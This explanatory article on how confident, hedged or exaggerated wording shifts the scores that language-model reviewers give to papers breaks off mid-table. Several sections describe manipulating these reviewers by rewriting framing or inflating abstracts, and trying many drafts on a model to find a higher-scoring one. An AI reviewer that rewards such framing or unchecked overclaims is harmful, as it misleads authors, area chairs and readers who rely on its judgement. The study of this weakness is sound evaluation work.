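# How confident or exaggerated framing changes the scores that language-model reviewers give to research papers

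## Language models as reviewers, and what it means to change only the framing

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal or conference accepts them. The main venues in machine learning are large annual conferences, and language models now write some of their reviews. A language-model reviewer receives a paper and a review form and returns a written review with numerical scores. A paper's framing is how it presents its work (tone, emphasis, stated importance), as distinct from its methods, data and results. In several recent experiments, researchers change the framing while trying to hold the science fixed, and measure how the scores change.

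### The review form, and how a model fills it in

The *2026 Reviewer Guide* for ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, describes the review procedure. A reviewer reads the paper and works out what problem it tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. The reviewer then summarises the paper, lists its strong and weak points, and recommends acceptance or rejection. Authors can reply and revise, and reviewers can change their minds. The area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, relies on the reviews to make a decision.

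Reviews include scores as well as text. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, lists an overall rating, sub-scores for soundness, contribution and presentation, and a score for the reviewer's own confidence. ICLR accepted 5,343 of 19,809 submissions that year, about 27%.

The overall rating usually runs up to 10, though not always in steps of one. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 12 models, lists every whole number from 1 to 10 for the 2022 NeurIPS conference (Neural Information Processing Systems), but only 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 for ICLR in 2023 and 2025. So when the average rises by half a point, some papers have moved a step or more while others have stayed where they were.

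Area chairs make the final decision, so no rating guarantees acceptance, and experimenters have to choose the threshold at which a rating counts as an accept. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, set it at 4.5 on a scale where 5 means "borderline / weak accept". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, count only ratings of 6 or more as accepts, and note that human reviewers gave accepted ICLR 2026 papers an average of 5.39. A rating of 5 is therefore an accept in the first study but would be a reject in the second, which matters when comparing how many decisions flipped in each.

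An experimenter gets a review from a language model by sending it the paper and a prompt that takes the place of the review form. Macharla Vasu and colleagues converted each PDF to text, removed the authors' names, cut everything after the references and dropped the figures but kept their captions. In the prompt, they told the model that it was reviewing for a top machine-learning conference and should judge only what the paper contained. They defined four criteria (soundness, significance, evidence and clarity, each scored from 1 to 4), gave a verbal label to every point of the ten-point rating scale, and required strengths, weaknesses, suggestions and scores in a fixed format that a program can read. One call to the model returns the whole review. Other prompts are much less detailed. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reviewing behaviour, compares detailed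 prompts built from each conference's own instructions with a short generic one that imitates a lazy reviewer.

Scores depend heavily on the model. In the 12-model benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B rated ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points above the human average, and GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points below it. A score of 6 therefore means little unless we compare it with another score from the same model.

### Machine reviews at real conferences

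*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest official trial so far, at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26). Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled machine review alongside its human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), with a code interpreter and web search available in some stages. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The run took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

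The language model's reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and the organisers did not use them to replace any human reviewer. Any effect of framing on those reviews could therefore influence a decision only through the people who read them. Among committee members who answered the survey, 13.8% agreed that the model's review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed.

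Unofficial use is harder to measure, and there the scores do count. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a text detector over the reviews of ICLR 2026 and classed 15,899 of them as fully machine-written. More than half showed at least some machine involvement, including editing. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the detector, so these results should be treated with some care. However, in a control test on reviews from 2022, the detector never classed a fully human review as fully machine-written, though this test doesn't measure how many machine-written reviews it missed. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, also report validating the detector's labels before using them on the full set of 75,800 reviews.

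A reviewer can paste in machine-written text and still choose the rating, so the text alone doesn't prove that the machine chose it. Emi found that ratings rose with the amount of machine involvement and concluded that reviewers were delegating the judgement as well as the writing. That is plausible, though reviewers who delegate may simply be more lenient.

Conferences have not settled on a policy for the use of language models in reviewing. ICLR restated in its *Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews* that reviewers must disclose any use of a language model and are responsible for what it produces. NeurIPS is running an *AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment* in 2026 that randomly assigns participating reviewers, paper by paper, to work unassisted or with one of two versions of a language-model assistant.

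### One finding, written four ways

Suppose a new training method raises a classifier's accuracy from 71% to 74% on two image datasets. The authors could write:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Hedged | The results suggest that our method may improve accuracy on the two datasets (from 71% to 74%). |
| Boosted | The results clearly demonstrate that our method improves accuracy on the two datasets (from 71% to 74%). |
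| Hyped | Our groundbreaking method delivers a remarkable leap in accuracy on the two datasets (from 71% to 74%). |
| Overclaimed | Our method improves accuracy on any image dataset (from 71% to 74% in our tests). |

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "suggest" or "may", that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim. A booster, such as "clearly" or "demonstrate", strengthens it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used the linguist Ken Hyland's lists to count hedges and boosters in the original text of 504 ICLR papers. They found about 1.9 boosters and 1.5 hedges per thousand words, so neither is common in this kind of prose.

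Hype is promotional language. Calling work "groundbreaking" asserts its importance, which the reviewer is supposed to assess independently, but adds nothing a reader could check against the data. Overclaiming means stating more than the paper's evidence supports, such as claiming that a result holds for all datasets after testing only two. The overclaimed sentence differs from the others in content as well as tone, and a reviewer can catch it by comparing it with the experiments.

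Tone and content are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Macharla Vasu and colleagues wanted to change how confident a sentence sounds without changing the claim's "substantive strength", and they told the rewriting model to avoid exaggerated or promotional wording. Their confident versions therefore contain boosters but, if the model followed this instruction, no hype. Yet in their published sample rewrites, papers that "differ" in quality become papers that "invariably differ", and a rewrite that "should preserve" the content becomes one that "preserves" it. Read strictly, the first change turns an observation into a universal claim, and the second turns a requirement into a statement that it was met. These changes are small and may not be slips at all, but any experiment of this type will probably contain some slips.

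### Tone, emphasis and claims beyond the evidence

When a paper sounds more impressive and its score goes up, any of three different things may have happened, and the experiments are easier to understand if we separate them.

A change from "may improve" to "improves" may be only a change in tone. In their study of rhetoric, Li and colleagues include this under "novelty stance", which they define as more or less assertive framing of claims that the paper supports.

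They may instead have given real results more prominence. In the example above, they could move the accuracy figures into the abstract, or point out that errors fell by about a tenth, from 29% to 26%. Both changes are accurate and use data already in the paper. The same study calls this "evidence framing" and treats it separately. If a rating rises after such a change, the reviewer may have taken account of a result it had missed before, so the fault might be in the old rating rather than the new one.

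A paper may also claim more than it shows. The rhetoric study tried to exclude this by allowing broader statements of scope only "within supported boundaries". *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included it on purpose. That study changed only the abstract, in three ways: a paraphrase that keeps the exact meaning, a new abstract written from a summary of the paper, and a version that exaggerates the contributions. A higher rating for the exaggerated abstract suggests that the reviewer did not check it against the rest of the paper. That explanation doesn't apply to the paraphrase, which adds no new claims. A higher rating for the new abstract is the hardest to interpret, since it may be a better abstract.

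### When a change in the score is an error

The abstract-rewriting study of Li and colleagues contains a formal answer. Let V(x) be the score that a consensus of expert and responsible human reviewers would give to manuscript x, and let f(x) be the score from the language model. A rewritten manuscript x′ has the same merit if

|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε,

where ε allows for the ordinary noise of human reviewing. The model is in error when f(x′) is much higher than f(x) even though x′ meets this condition. By the same reasoning an unearned drop is an error too.

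The definition depends on V, which could mean either the scores that people actually give or the scores they ought to give. Under the first reading, the definition misses any bias that people share with the model, because both scores rise for the boosted paper. The second reading needs an outside standard for what the scores ought to be. The obvious candidate is the conferences' own criteria, which do give framing some weight.

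The NeurIPS *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* make clarity one of four criteria, alongside quality, significance and originality, so a rewrite that makes a paper easier to follow deserves some credit. The rhetoric study accepts this and examines whether wording also changes judgements of merit. The sub-scores help answer that question. If better prose raises the presentation score, the review form is working as intended. If the same experiments get a higher soundness score because the prose sounds more confident, it probably isn't, although a clearer account can sometimes help a reviewer see that a method is sound. In the 12-model benchmark of Li and colleagues, nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than human reviewers did, with GPT-5.4's share 15 percentage points lower.

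Authors know things that their tables do not show, such as how many runs failed or how delicate the settings were, and they can convey this by hedging. A reviewer who marks down a hedged paper may therefore be reasonably inferring that the evidence is weaker than it looks. In a rewriting experiment, the hedges come from a model that has no such private knowledge, but the reviewer cannot tell. A lower score for the hedged version therefore shows that the reviewer is sensitive to wording, but does not by itself show that the same reaction would be wrong when the authors chose the hedges themselves.

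This defence has limits. A hedged claim needs less support than a flat one. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, has reviewers judge whether a paper's claims are supported by "clear and convincing evidence", and a three-point gain in accuracy on two datasets is better evidence for "may improve" than for "improves". By that standard, hedging should raise the soundness score or leave it unchanged, and if it lowers any score, that should be significance. The conferences also say they want caution. NeurIPS counts it towards quality when authors are "careful and honest" about strengths and weaknesses, and the sample negative review in ICLR's guide lists an over-claim among the paper's faults. Hedges are also informative only while they reflect real doubt, and any author can now have a language model remove them. Once enough authors do, reviewers who mark down hedging will be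 penalising those who reported their doubts honestly. In the rhetoric study, Li and colleagues warn that machine reviewers may be penalising appropriately cautious writing.

Two empirical questions remain. The first is how much ratings change when only the framing changes. Baumann and colleagues report an average gain of 0.45 points from having a model rewrite whole papers, but that gain needs to be compared with how much a model's scores vary when it reviews the same text twice, and with the distance to the acceptance threshold. The second is whether human reviewers' ratings change less between the same two versions. If they change just as much, a conference that brings in language models acquires no new bias of this kind. It would still make the existing bias easier to exploit, because an author can try twenty drafts on a model before the deadline but cannot do that with a committee.

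## Building the rewrites and measuring the shift

To measure how much framing changes a rating, researchers have a language model review two versions of the same paper and subtract one rating from the other. Comparing different papers would not work, because stronger papers also tend to be more polished and confident. But a rewrite can change the science without anyone noticing, and ratings vary by chance even when the text stays the same.

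### Choosing and preparing the papers

Researchers usually sample both good and bad papers to see whether quality changes how the reviewer reacts to the framing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues drew 12 accepted and 12 rejected papers from each of the 21 subject areas of ICLR 2026, for a total of 504. Accepted papers make up half of this sample but only about 27% of ICLR submissions, so an average over the sample may not match the average over a real batch of submissions. In their study of rhetoric, Li and colleagues drew 20 papers from each of six bands of average human rating.

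A reviewing model's training data may include a paper and the decision on it. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 submissions with public decisions. It recognised 28 and named the right first author all 27 times it gave a name. Prior exposure to a decision may pull a model's scores towards that decision whatever the wording, which would shrink the score difference between two versions of a paper. Macharla Vasu and colleagues therefore used only models whose training data ended before 2026, while Guo's main tests used ICLR 2027 submissions still awaiting decisions.

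Li and colleagues next anonymized each paper by having a model delete names, affiliations, acknowledgements and identifying links from its source files. They then compared the result with the submission by hand. This anonymized version was the baseline and the starting point for every rewrite.

The baseline needs the same preparation as the rewrites. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cut the appendices and told the rewriting model to delete any mention of them. If the unmodified originals kept phrases such as "see Appendix B", they differ from the rewrites in this way as well as in framing, a problem that comparing two rewrites avoids.

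### Making the new version

Both teams used a language model to do the rewriting, but they gave it very different amounts of freedom. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite one section at a time without seeing the rest of the paper, so that it could not bring in material from elsewhere. It therefore also could not check whether a firmer sentence in the introduction still matched the experiments. The edits were light, leaving about 80% of sentences unchanged in the confident versions and 72% in the cautious ones.

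Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the complete source files and told them to rewrite every substantial paragraph, including captions and the discussion of results. They asked the models to preserve methods, values and findings, but not the exact meaning of each sentence. Heavier rewriting gives framing more chance to affect the score, but it also makes unintended changes to the content more likely. One study may therefore find a larger effect than another because it rewrote the papers more heavily.

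### Checking that the science stayed the same

The commonest automatic check uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cut each paper into passages, matched each one with its closest counterpart in the other version, and averaged the similarities. The averages for their rewrites lay between 0.997 and 0.999.

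Those figures are weak evidence that the rewrites preserved the original claims. The cautious rewrites contained nine times as many hedges as the originals and still scored 0.998 for similarity. A measure that barely changes with that much added hedging will probably also miss a claim that has become slightly broader. Averaging makes such changes even harder to detect, because in a paper of 60 passages, one passage whose similarity falls from 1 to 0.9 lowers the average by less than 0.002. The same team also compared the words themselves, giving rare words more weight. This shows whether technical terms survived, but a claim can become broader while keeping all of them.

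Factual-consistency scores test more directly whether the rewrites kept the original content. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used AlignScore, a model that estimates how well one text agrees with the facts in another. They compared each original and rewrite in both directions and averaged the two scores. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the cautious ones 0.895. When they deleted hedges and boosters before comparing, the cautious score rose to 0.935, so part of the shortfall came from the intended change in wording. The rest could come from hedging that the word list does not cover, such as "seeking to preserve" in one of their sample rewrites, or from altered content.

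Averaging the scores from the two directions can also hide a rewrite that claims more than the original. Suppose a rewrite changes "improves accuracy on the two datasets" to "improves accuracy on any image dataset". The rewrite supports the original, because a result that holds for every image dataset also holds for these two, but the original does not support the rewrite. The average therefore falls between a passing score and a failing one. The one-way score from original to rewrite would be more useful for detecting this kind of error.

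Researchers can also lock parts of a paper. Li and colleagues used a program to check that each rewrite preserved the baseline's citations, labels, links, image files, mathematical environments, code and bibliography. The program sent any violation back to the rewriting model for repair, and the team discarded outputs that still failed. The model could edit tables but was instructed to keep the underlying values. Locks reliably protect what they cover, but they cannot cover the sentences that interpret an equation or a result, because the experiment is meant to change those sentences.

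Deleting the last four words of "Our method improves accuracy on the two datasets" removes the limit on the claim, but it leaves the technical terms, equations and numbers intact and hardly moves the embedding. A person would catch the change if they checked the claim against the experiments, but could easily miss it if they compared the two sentences and found both reasonable. A series of small changes, each defensible on its own, is harder still to spot. Li and colleagues produced 4,080 rewrites, and reading them all at half an hour each would take more than 2,000 hours. A more realistic plan would be for specialists to read a random sample, list each claim with its conditions, and judge it without knowing which version it came from.

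Some designs change the content as well as the framing. In *Surface or Substance?*, Al-Amodi (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score abstracts out of 100 before and after changing how they used numbers. Removing the numbers lowered scores by about 2 points, and adding plausible numbers to abstracts that had none raised scores by about 1.6. Al-Amodi treats these as surface changes only. But a reviewer who receives only the abstract learns more from "a 23% improvement" than from "an improvement", so a higher score may be a sensible response to more information.

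### Checking that the wording did change

If a rewrite fails to move the score, the reviewer may be robust, or the rewrite may have been too weak. Researchers therefore need to confirm that the wording changed as intended. Macharla Vasu and colleagues repeated their count of hedges and boosters on the rewrites:

| Version | Boosters per 1,000 words | Hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 |
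| Confident | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Cautious | 0.7 | 13.6 |

Both versions shifted in the intended direction, but the cautious one shifted much more. In a 6,000-word paper, the confident version has about 8 more boosters and 4 fewer hedges than the original, while the cautious version has about 73 more hedges. A difference between their scores may therefore come more from the added hedging than from the added confidence.

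The word-list count matches whole words regardless of how they are used, so "clearly" in "clearly labelled axes" would count as a booster. A word list also can't measure whether a paper gives its best result more prominence. Li and colleagues told the rewriting model to check its own work by confirming that every major section showed visible edits in the requested direction.

Another way to test a rewrite is to tell the reviewer to weigh the quality that was changed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also rewrote papers in English typical of native and of non-native writers, and found almost no difference in the ratings. They then told the reviewing models to place substantial weight on linguistic style. On the same 126 papers, GPT-5.5 preferred the native-style version 1.2 times as often as the other without this instruction, and 6.8 times as often with it. GPT-5.5 could therefore tell the versions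 apart, which makes its small preference without the instruction more believable. For GLM 4.7, the ratio stayed at about 1 even with the instruction, so the test is largely inconclusive for that model.

### Separating framing from the effect of any edit

A model that rewrites a paper also changes the prose in ways unrelated to its instructions. It may smooth clumsy sentences or make good ones duller, and these changes may raise or lower the reviewing model's score. The difference in score between a confident rewrite and the original therefore combines the effect of these changes with the effect of confidence.

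Li and colleagues deal with this by rewriting every paper in two opposite directions from the same baseline. Let s₀ be the rating of the original, e the effect of rewriting as such, f₊ the gain from favourable framing and f₋ the loss from unfavourable framing. Then

s₊ = s₀ + e + f₊
s₋ = s₀ + e − f₋
s₊ − s₋ = f₊ + f₋

and e drops out of the difference.

The general effect of rewriting can be larger than the effect of framing. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the originals from Macharla Vasu and colleagues an average of 5.29, the confident versions 4.74 and the cautious versions 4.52. A researcher with only the confident versions would have concluded that confidence lowers scores by about half a point. Comparing both versions shows that confident wording scored 0.22 higher than cautious wording, and that something other than framing lowered both scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated both kinds of rewrite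 below the originals. Rewriting can also raise scores. In the rhetoric study, Qwen 3.5 Flash raised its ratings by 0.20 when GPT-5.5 made the technical language more formal, and by 0.15 when GPT-5.5 made it plainer.

The subtraction works only if e is the same in both directions. If cautious versions are also longer or clumsier, the difference includes a penalty for that. The difference also combines the reward for confidence with the penalty for caution, and separating them requires comparing each version with the original, which brings e back in. Macharla Vasu and colleagues reduced the problem with smaller edits, adding or removing hedges and boosters while keeping the surrounding text of a rewrite fixed.

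To test whether stating limitations affects the score, Guo deleted statements of limitations and negative results from one copy of each paper, a median of 1,300 characters. As a control, Guo deleted a similar amount of background text, about other work or general context, from another copy, so any difference between the two copies' scores should not come from length. The match is imperfect because background passages tend to be near the start of a paper and limitations near the end, but it is still much better than comparing the cut paper with the full one.

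### Reviewing the versions and comparing the scores

The reviewing model receives one version at a time, with the same instructions and no hint that another version exists. Researchers often collect only one review per version because of the cost. Li and colleagues spent $29,166 on model calls, about 70% of it on the rewriting.

A single review score is noisy. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review 10 papers 10 times, the standard deviation for a single paper was 0.48 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The difference between two single reviews has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.7 and 1.75 points respectively, so a one-point change on one paper is weak evidence that a rewrite affected the score. Averaging the difference over 504 papers reduces its standard deviation to about 0.03 and 0.08 points.

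Researchers summarise the comparison in several ways. Call the two versions A and B, let dᵢ be the rating of version A of paper i minus the rating of its version B, and let n be the number of papers. The mean paired difference is

d̄ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ.

The sign test ignores the size of each difference. Let W be the number of papers on which A scored higher and L the number on which B did, leaving out ties. If wording made no difference, each of these papers would be as likely to favour A as B, like a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven:

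p = 2 × Σ C(W+L, k) / 2^(W+L), summed from k = max(W, L) to W+L, and capped at 1.

Here C(W+L, k) is the number of ways to choose k papers out of W+L. The preference ratio is simply W/L.

For the decision-flip rate, let τ be the acceptance threshold and count separately in each direction:

flips towards A = (number of papers with A ≥ τ and B < τ) / n
flips towards B = (number of papers with B ≥ τ and A < τ) / n.

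Suppose A scores one point higher on 30 papers out of 100, B scores one point higher on 10, and 60 are tied. The mean paired difference is only 0.2 points, even though the preference ratio is 3 and the p-value is about 0.002. If 8 of the 30 gains and 3 of the 10 losses cross the threshold, the flip rates are 8% and 3%, a net gain of 5 percentage points for A. The preference ratio could also be 3 with no ties, so it is hard to interpret without the share of ties.

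Flip rates need care because noise alone produces flips. In the comparison of native and non-native English, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted only the native version of 11.1% of papers and only the non-native version of 10.9%. The decision changed for more than a fifth of the papers, but neither version had a real advantage. When Guo had Gemini 3.8 Flash review 24 unchanged papers again, 5 crossed the threshold, two upwards and three downwards. The difference between the number of flips in each direction is therefore more informative than the total. A low flip rate can also mislead. No paper flipped with Qwen3 VL, but its ratings averaged 8.0 for both English styles, so far above the threshold of 4.5 that the wording would have had to move a paper's rating by several points to flip it.

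The same caution applies to a success rate that counts only the papers whose score went up. Gemini 3.5 Flash rated the native version higher for 33% of papers and lower for 32%, so reporting only the 33% would make chance variation look like an effect.

Li and colleagues compared the 12 rewrites by each rewriting model with the same review of the original, so if that review was too harsh, all of the rewrites appear to gain. They therefore averaged within each paper before combining papers, and calculated their margins of error by resampling whole papers. Subtracting the score change in one direction from the change in the other cancels the shared error. The 12 average effects differed by at most 0.098 points when they used one GPT-5 mini review instead of the mean of three, though some of that agreement is automatic because the single review was one of the three.

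### Low scores that rise by themselves

Many papers that have just received a low score would gain points if scored again without any rewriting. Authors are most likely to rewrite these papers, and an experimenter may also want to start with them because they have room to improve.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's ratings average 5, and that half of their variance comes from lasting differences between papers and half from luck. Now take the papers that scored 3. They are partly weaker papers and partly unlucky ones. On a second review of the identical text, the bad luck does not repeat, and their average rises to 4. In general, with mean μ and a share r of the variance due to lasting differences,

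expected second score = μ + r × (first score − μ).

With r = 0.5 and a first score of 3, this gives 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4. Papers that first scored 7 fall to 6 in the same way. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the researcher had rewritten the low-scoring papers between the two reviews, the whole one-point rise would have appeared to come from the rewrite.

In Li and colleagues' study, papers that GPT-5.5 had first rated from 1 to 3 gained 0.58 points when the rewrite made claims of novelty more assertive, and 0.50 when it made them more cautious. Both kinds of rewrite lowered the scores of papers that Qwen 3.5 Flash had first rated from 8 to 10. Li and colleagues note that part of this may be due to regression to the mean and to the limits of the scale, since a paper rated 10 cannot rise.

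Grouping the same papers by human rating is a useful check, because random error in a model's first review is unrelated to the human ratings. When the rewriting models applied all the favourable changes at once, the average score change ranged from +1.42 for papers that the reviewing model had first rated lowest to −0.88 for those it had rated highest. When the papers were grouped by human rating instead, the average change stayed between +0.10 and +0.28. Much of the apparent link with the starting score therefore probably comes from how the papers were grouped. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing papers at random or by human rating. If they need low-scoring papers, they can have the model review each original again and use the new score as a fair baseline.

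### The best of twenty equal rewrites

Luck enters in a similar way when someone writes many versions and keeps the winner. Suppose an author produces 20 rewrites that are all exactly as good as the original, and judges each by the mean of six reviews. If single reviews have a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure, though close to that of several real models), the mean of six has a standard deviation of

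0.5 / √6 ≈ 0.204.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 such means lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true value. The winner therefore appears better by

1.87 × 0.204 ≈ 0.38 points,

although the author has improved nothing. The illusion grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of reviews:

| Equal rewrites to choose from | Apparent gain, one review each | Apparent gain, six reviews each |
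|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.51 |

To remove it, the author gets six new reviews of the winner and ignores the reviews used to select it. The new average is as likely to be too high as too low, so the expected gain is zero.

Real rewrites differ in quality, so part of the winner's gain remains when it is reviewed again. If the true scores of the 20 versions had a standard deviation of 0.2, the winner would appear about 0.53 points better than the average rewrite, and about half of that advantage would remain in fresh reviews. A study that searches for the best-scoring version therefore has to report scores from fresh reviews, since the scores used to choose the winner exaggerate its advantage. Li and colleagues avoided this selection by keeping every valid rewrite in the analysis, including those that lost points.

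Reporting only the largest of many results has the same effect. Li and colleagues state that favourable presentation of the evidence raised ratings by up to 0.93 points. That is the highest figure among 20 combinations of rewriting model, reviewing model and prompt, and the average was 0.29. Some combinations may be more sensitive than others, but chance probably also inflated the highest figure.

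## Confident and cautious wording throughout a paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether a paper gets a better rating when the whole text sounds surer of itself. Six models reviewed the confident and cautious versions of all 504 papers. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are commercial models, while Gemma 3, Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 have publicly available weights. All six gave the confident versions a higher average rating:

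| Reviewing model | Confident | Cautious | Gap | Preference ratio | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 0.14 | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.74 | 4.52 | 0.22 | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.51 | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
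| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.31 | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 0.78 | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

The models rank differently by gap than by preference ratio. GLM 4.7 has the widest gap, but its ratio is less than half that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM 4.7's ratings vary more from run to run, so both versions win some comparisons by chance, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

### The gap compared with the noise

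On any one paper the effect is hard to see. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the same text repeatedly, its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.49, so the difference between two single reviews has a standard deviation of

0.49 × √2 ≈ 0.69.

The average gap of 0.41 is smaller than that. Averaged over 504 papers, however, the noise shrinks to a standard error of

0.69 / √504 ≈ 0.03,

and the gap is about 13 times as large. The true margin of error is a little wider, because wording may matter more for some papers than for others and because the figure of 0.49 comes from only 10 papers, but it would have to be several times wider to cast doubt on the result. The evidence is weakest for Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose gap of 0.22 is less than three times its standard error.

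Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident and cautious versions the same rating for 54% of papers. It rated the confident version higher for 40% (about 202 papers) and the cautious version higher for 6% (about 29). A split this uneven would almost never occur by chance if the model were equally likely to favor either version. Across all six models, 85% of the pairs differed by at most one point, so the averages reflect many small shifts in the same direction rather than a few large drops.

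### Decisions that changed

Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version of about 106 papers and only the cautious version of about 14, so its acceptance rate was 18 percentage points higher for confident wording. Some of these differences are noise. When the same model compared versions in native-like and non-native-like English, it accepted only the native-like version for 7.5% of papers and only the non-native-like version for 8.5%, which gives a rough idea of how often chance flips a decision in each direction. For confident and cautious wording, the corresponding rates were 21.0% and 2.8%.

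The flip rates also depend on the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6's two averages fall on either side of the 4.5 threshold, so a small shift in score moves many papers across it. Gemma 3 had a larger gap between its averages, but both it and Qwen3 VL rated nearly every paper too high for the decision to flip. The prompt's scale calls 5 "borderline / weak accept" and 6 "marginally above acceptance threshold", so a threshold of 5.5 would have been about as defensible as 4.5. GLM 4.7 might then have shown the most flips, because its averages fall on either side of 5.5.

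The wording of the review prompt mattered much less. The team tested different prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 126 of the papers. The preference ratio was 9.0 with the full prompt, 8.8 without the criteria, the list of responsibilities and the labels on the rating scale, and 7.4 when they also removed the sentence that asks for fair and substantive feedback. It fell to 4.0 when they told the model to place substantial weight on style, which is surprising if confident prose counts as good style. But the ratio depends on the five to nine papers where the cautious version won, so the drop may be chance.

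### Whether confident wording raises a score

To separate any reward for confidence from the penalty for caution, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had the same models review the unedited originals. The table adds their average ratings for the non-native-like rewrites, which turn out to be a useful second baseline:

| Reviewing model | Original | Non-native-like rewrite | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
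| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six models gave the cautious versions lower scores than the originals, by 0.07 to 0.94 points. Only GPT-5.5 (by 0.07) and Gemma 3 (by 0.12) scored the confident versions higher than the originals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored them significantly lower, and the other two models' scores did not differ significantly.

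"Inflation" is therefore a poor word for the main result. The paper's conclusion that reviewing models "systematically reward confident rhetoric" is true when confident versions are compared with heavily hedged ones. But compared with the researchers' original wording, confident rewriting raised scores by about a tenth of a point at most, and it lowered them with two of the most widely used models.

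The non-native-like rewrites are a fairer baseline than the originals because the same model wrote both them and the confident versions, under the same rules about appendices, and they contain about as many hedges and boosters as the originals. Every reviewing model scored the confident versions within about 0.1 points of these rewrites. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the confident versions 0.55 points lower than the originals, but this drop disappears when the rewrites are the baseline, so confident wording probably did not cause it. The gain from favourable framing, f₊, is therefore close to zero, and the loss from unfavourable framing, f₋, makes up nearly the whole gap. However, the non-native-like rewrites changed about a third of the sentences and the confident ones only a fifth, so the side effects of rewriting may not be quite equal.

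### An uneven dose

The cautious rewrites added about 12 hedges per thousand words, while the confident ones added about one booster and removed less than one hedge.

This could produce an asymmetry even if every hedge cost the same. Suppose hedges account for Claude Sonnet 4.6's entire gap of 0.41 points. The two versions differ by 12.8 hedges per thousand words, so each costs about 0.03 points. Going from the original's 1.5 hedges to the confident version's 0.8 would then gain

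0.7 × 0.03 ≈ 0.02 points,

which is less than the standard error. The experiment could hardly have detected a reward of that size. It can't tell us how models would react to prose with ten times the usual number of boosters, either, and the authors had good reason not to try that, since such prose would soon slide into hype.

The cautious versions may also be more hesitant than anything a researcher would submit. Yang and Guo (2025), in *“We find that…” changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, counted 14.8 hedges and boosters together per thousand words in articles from 2020 in education, history, mechanical engineering and physics. They searched for more than 200 expressions, including "show", "find", "most" and "about", and checked each hit by hand. The cautious rewrites contain 14.3 per thousand words and the originals 3.4, but these were counted with a shorter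 list, so the rewrites would probably score well above 14.8 on Yang and Guo's. In the sample rewrites, experiments "appear" to rest on properties and researchers "attempt to assess" things they did assess, which is more diffident than most machine-learning papers.

### Hedges and boosters separately

To find out which words cause the gap, Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed one kind at a time. A program with word lists and simple rules edited the existing rewrites, and the three commercial models reviewed the results. Each cell gives the percentage of papers on which the edited version scored higher, and then the percentage on which it scored lower:

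| Edit | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version (from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words) | 7 / 23 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 40 |
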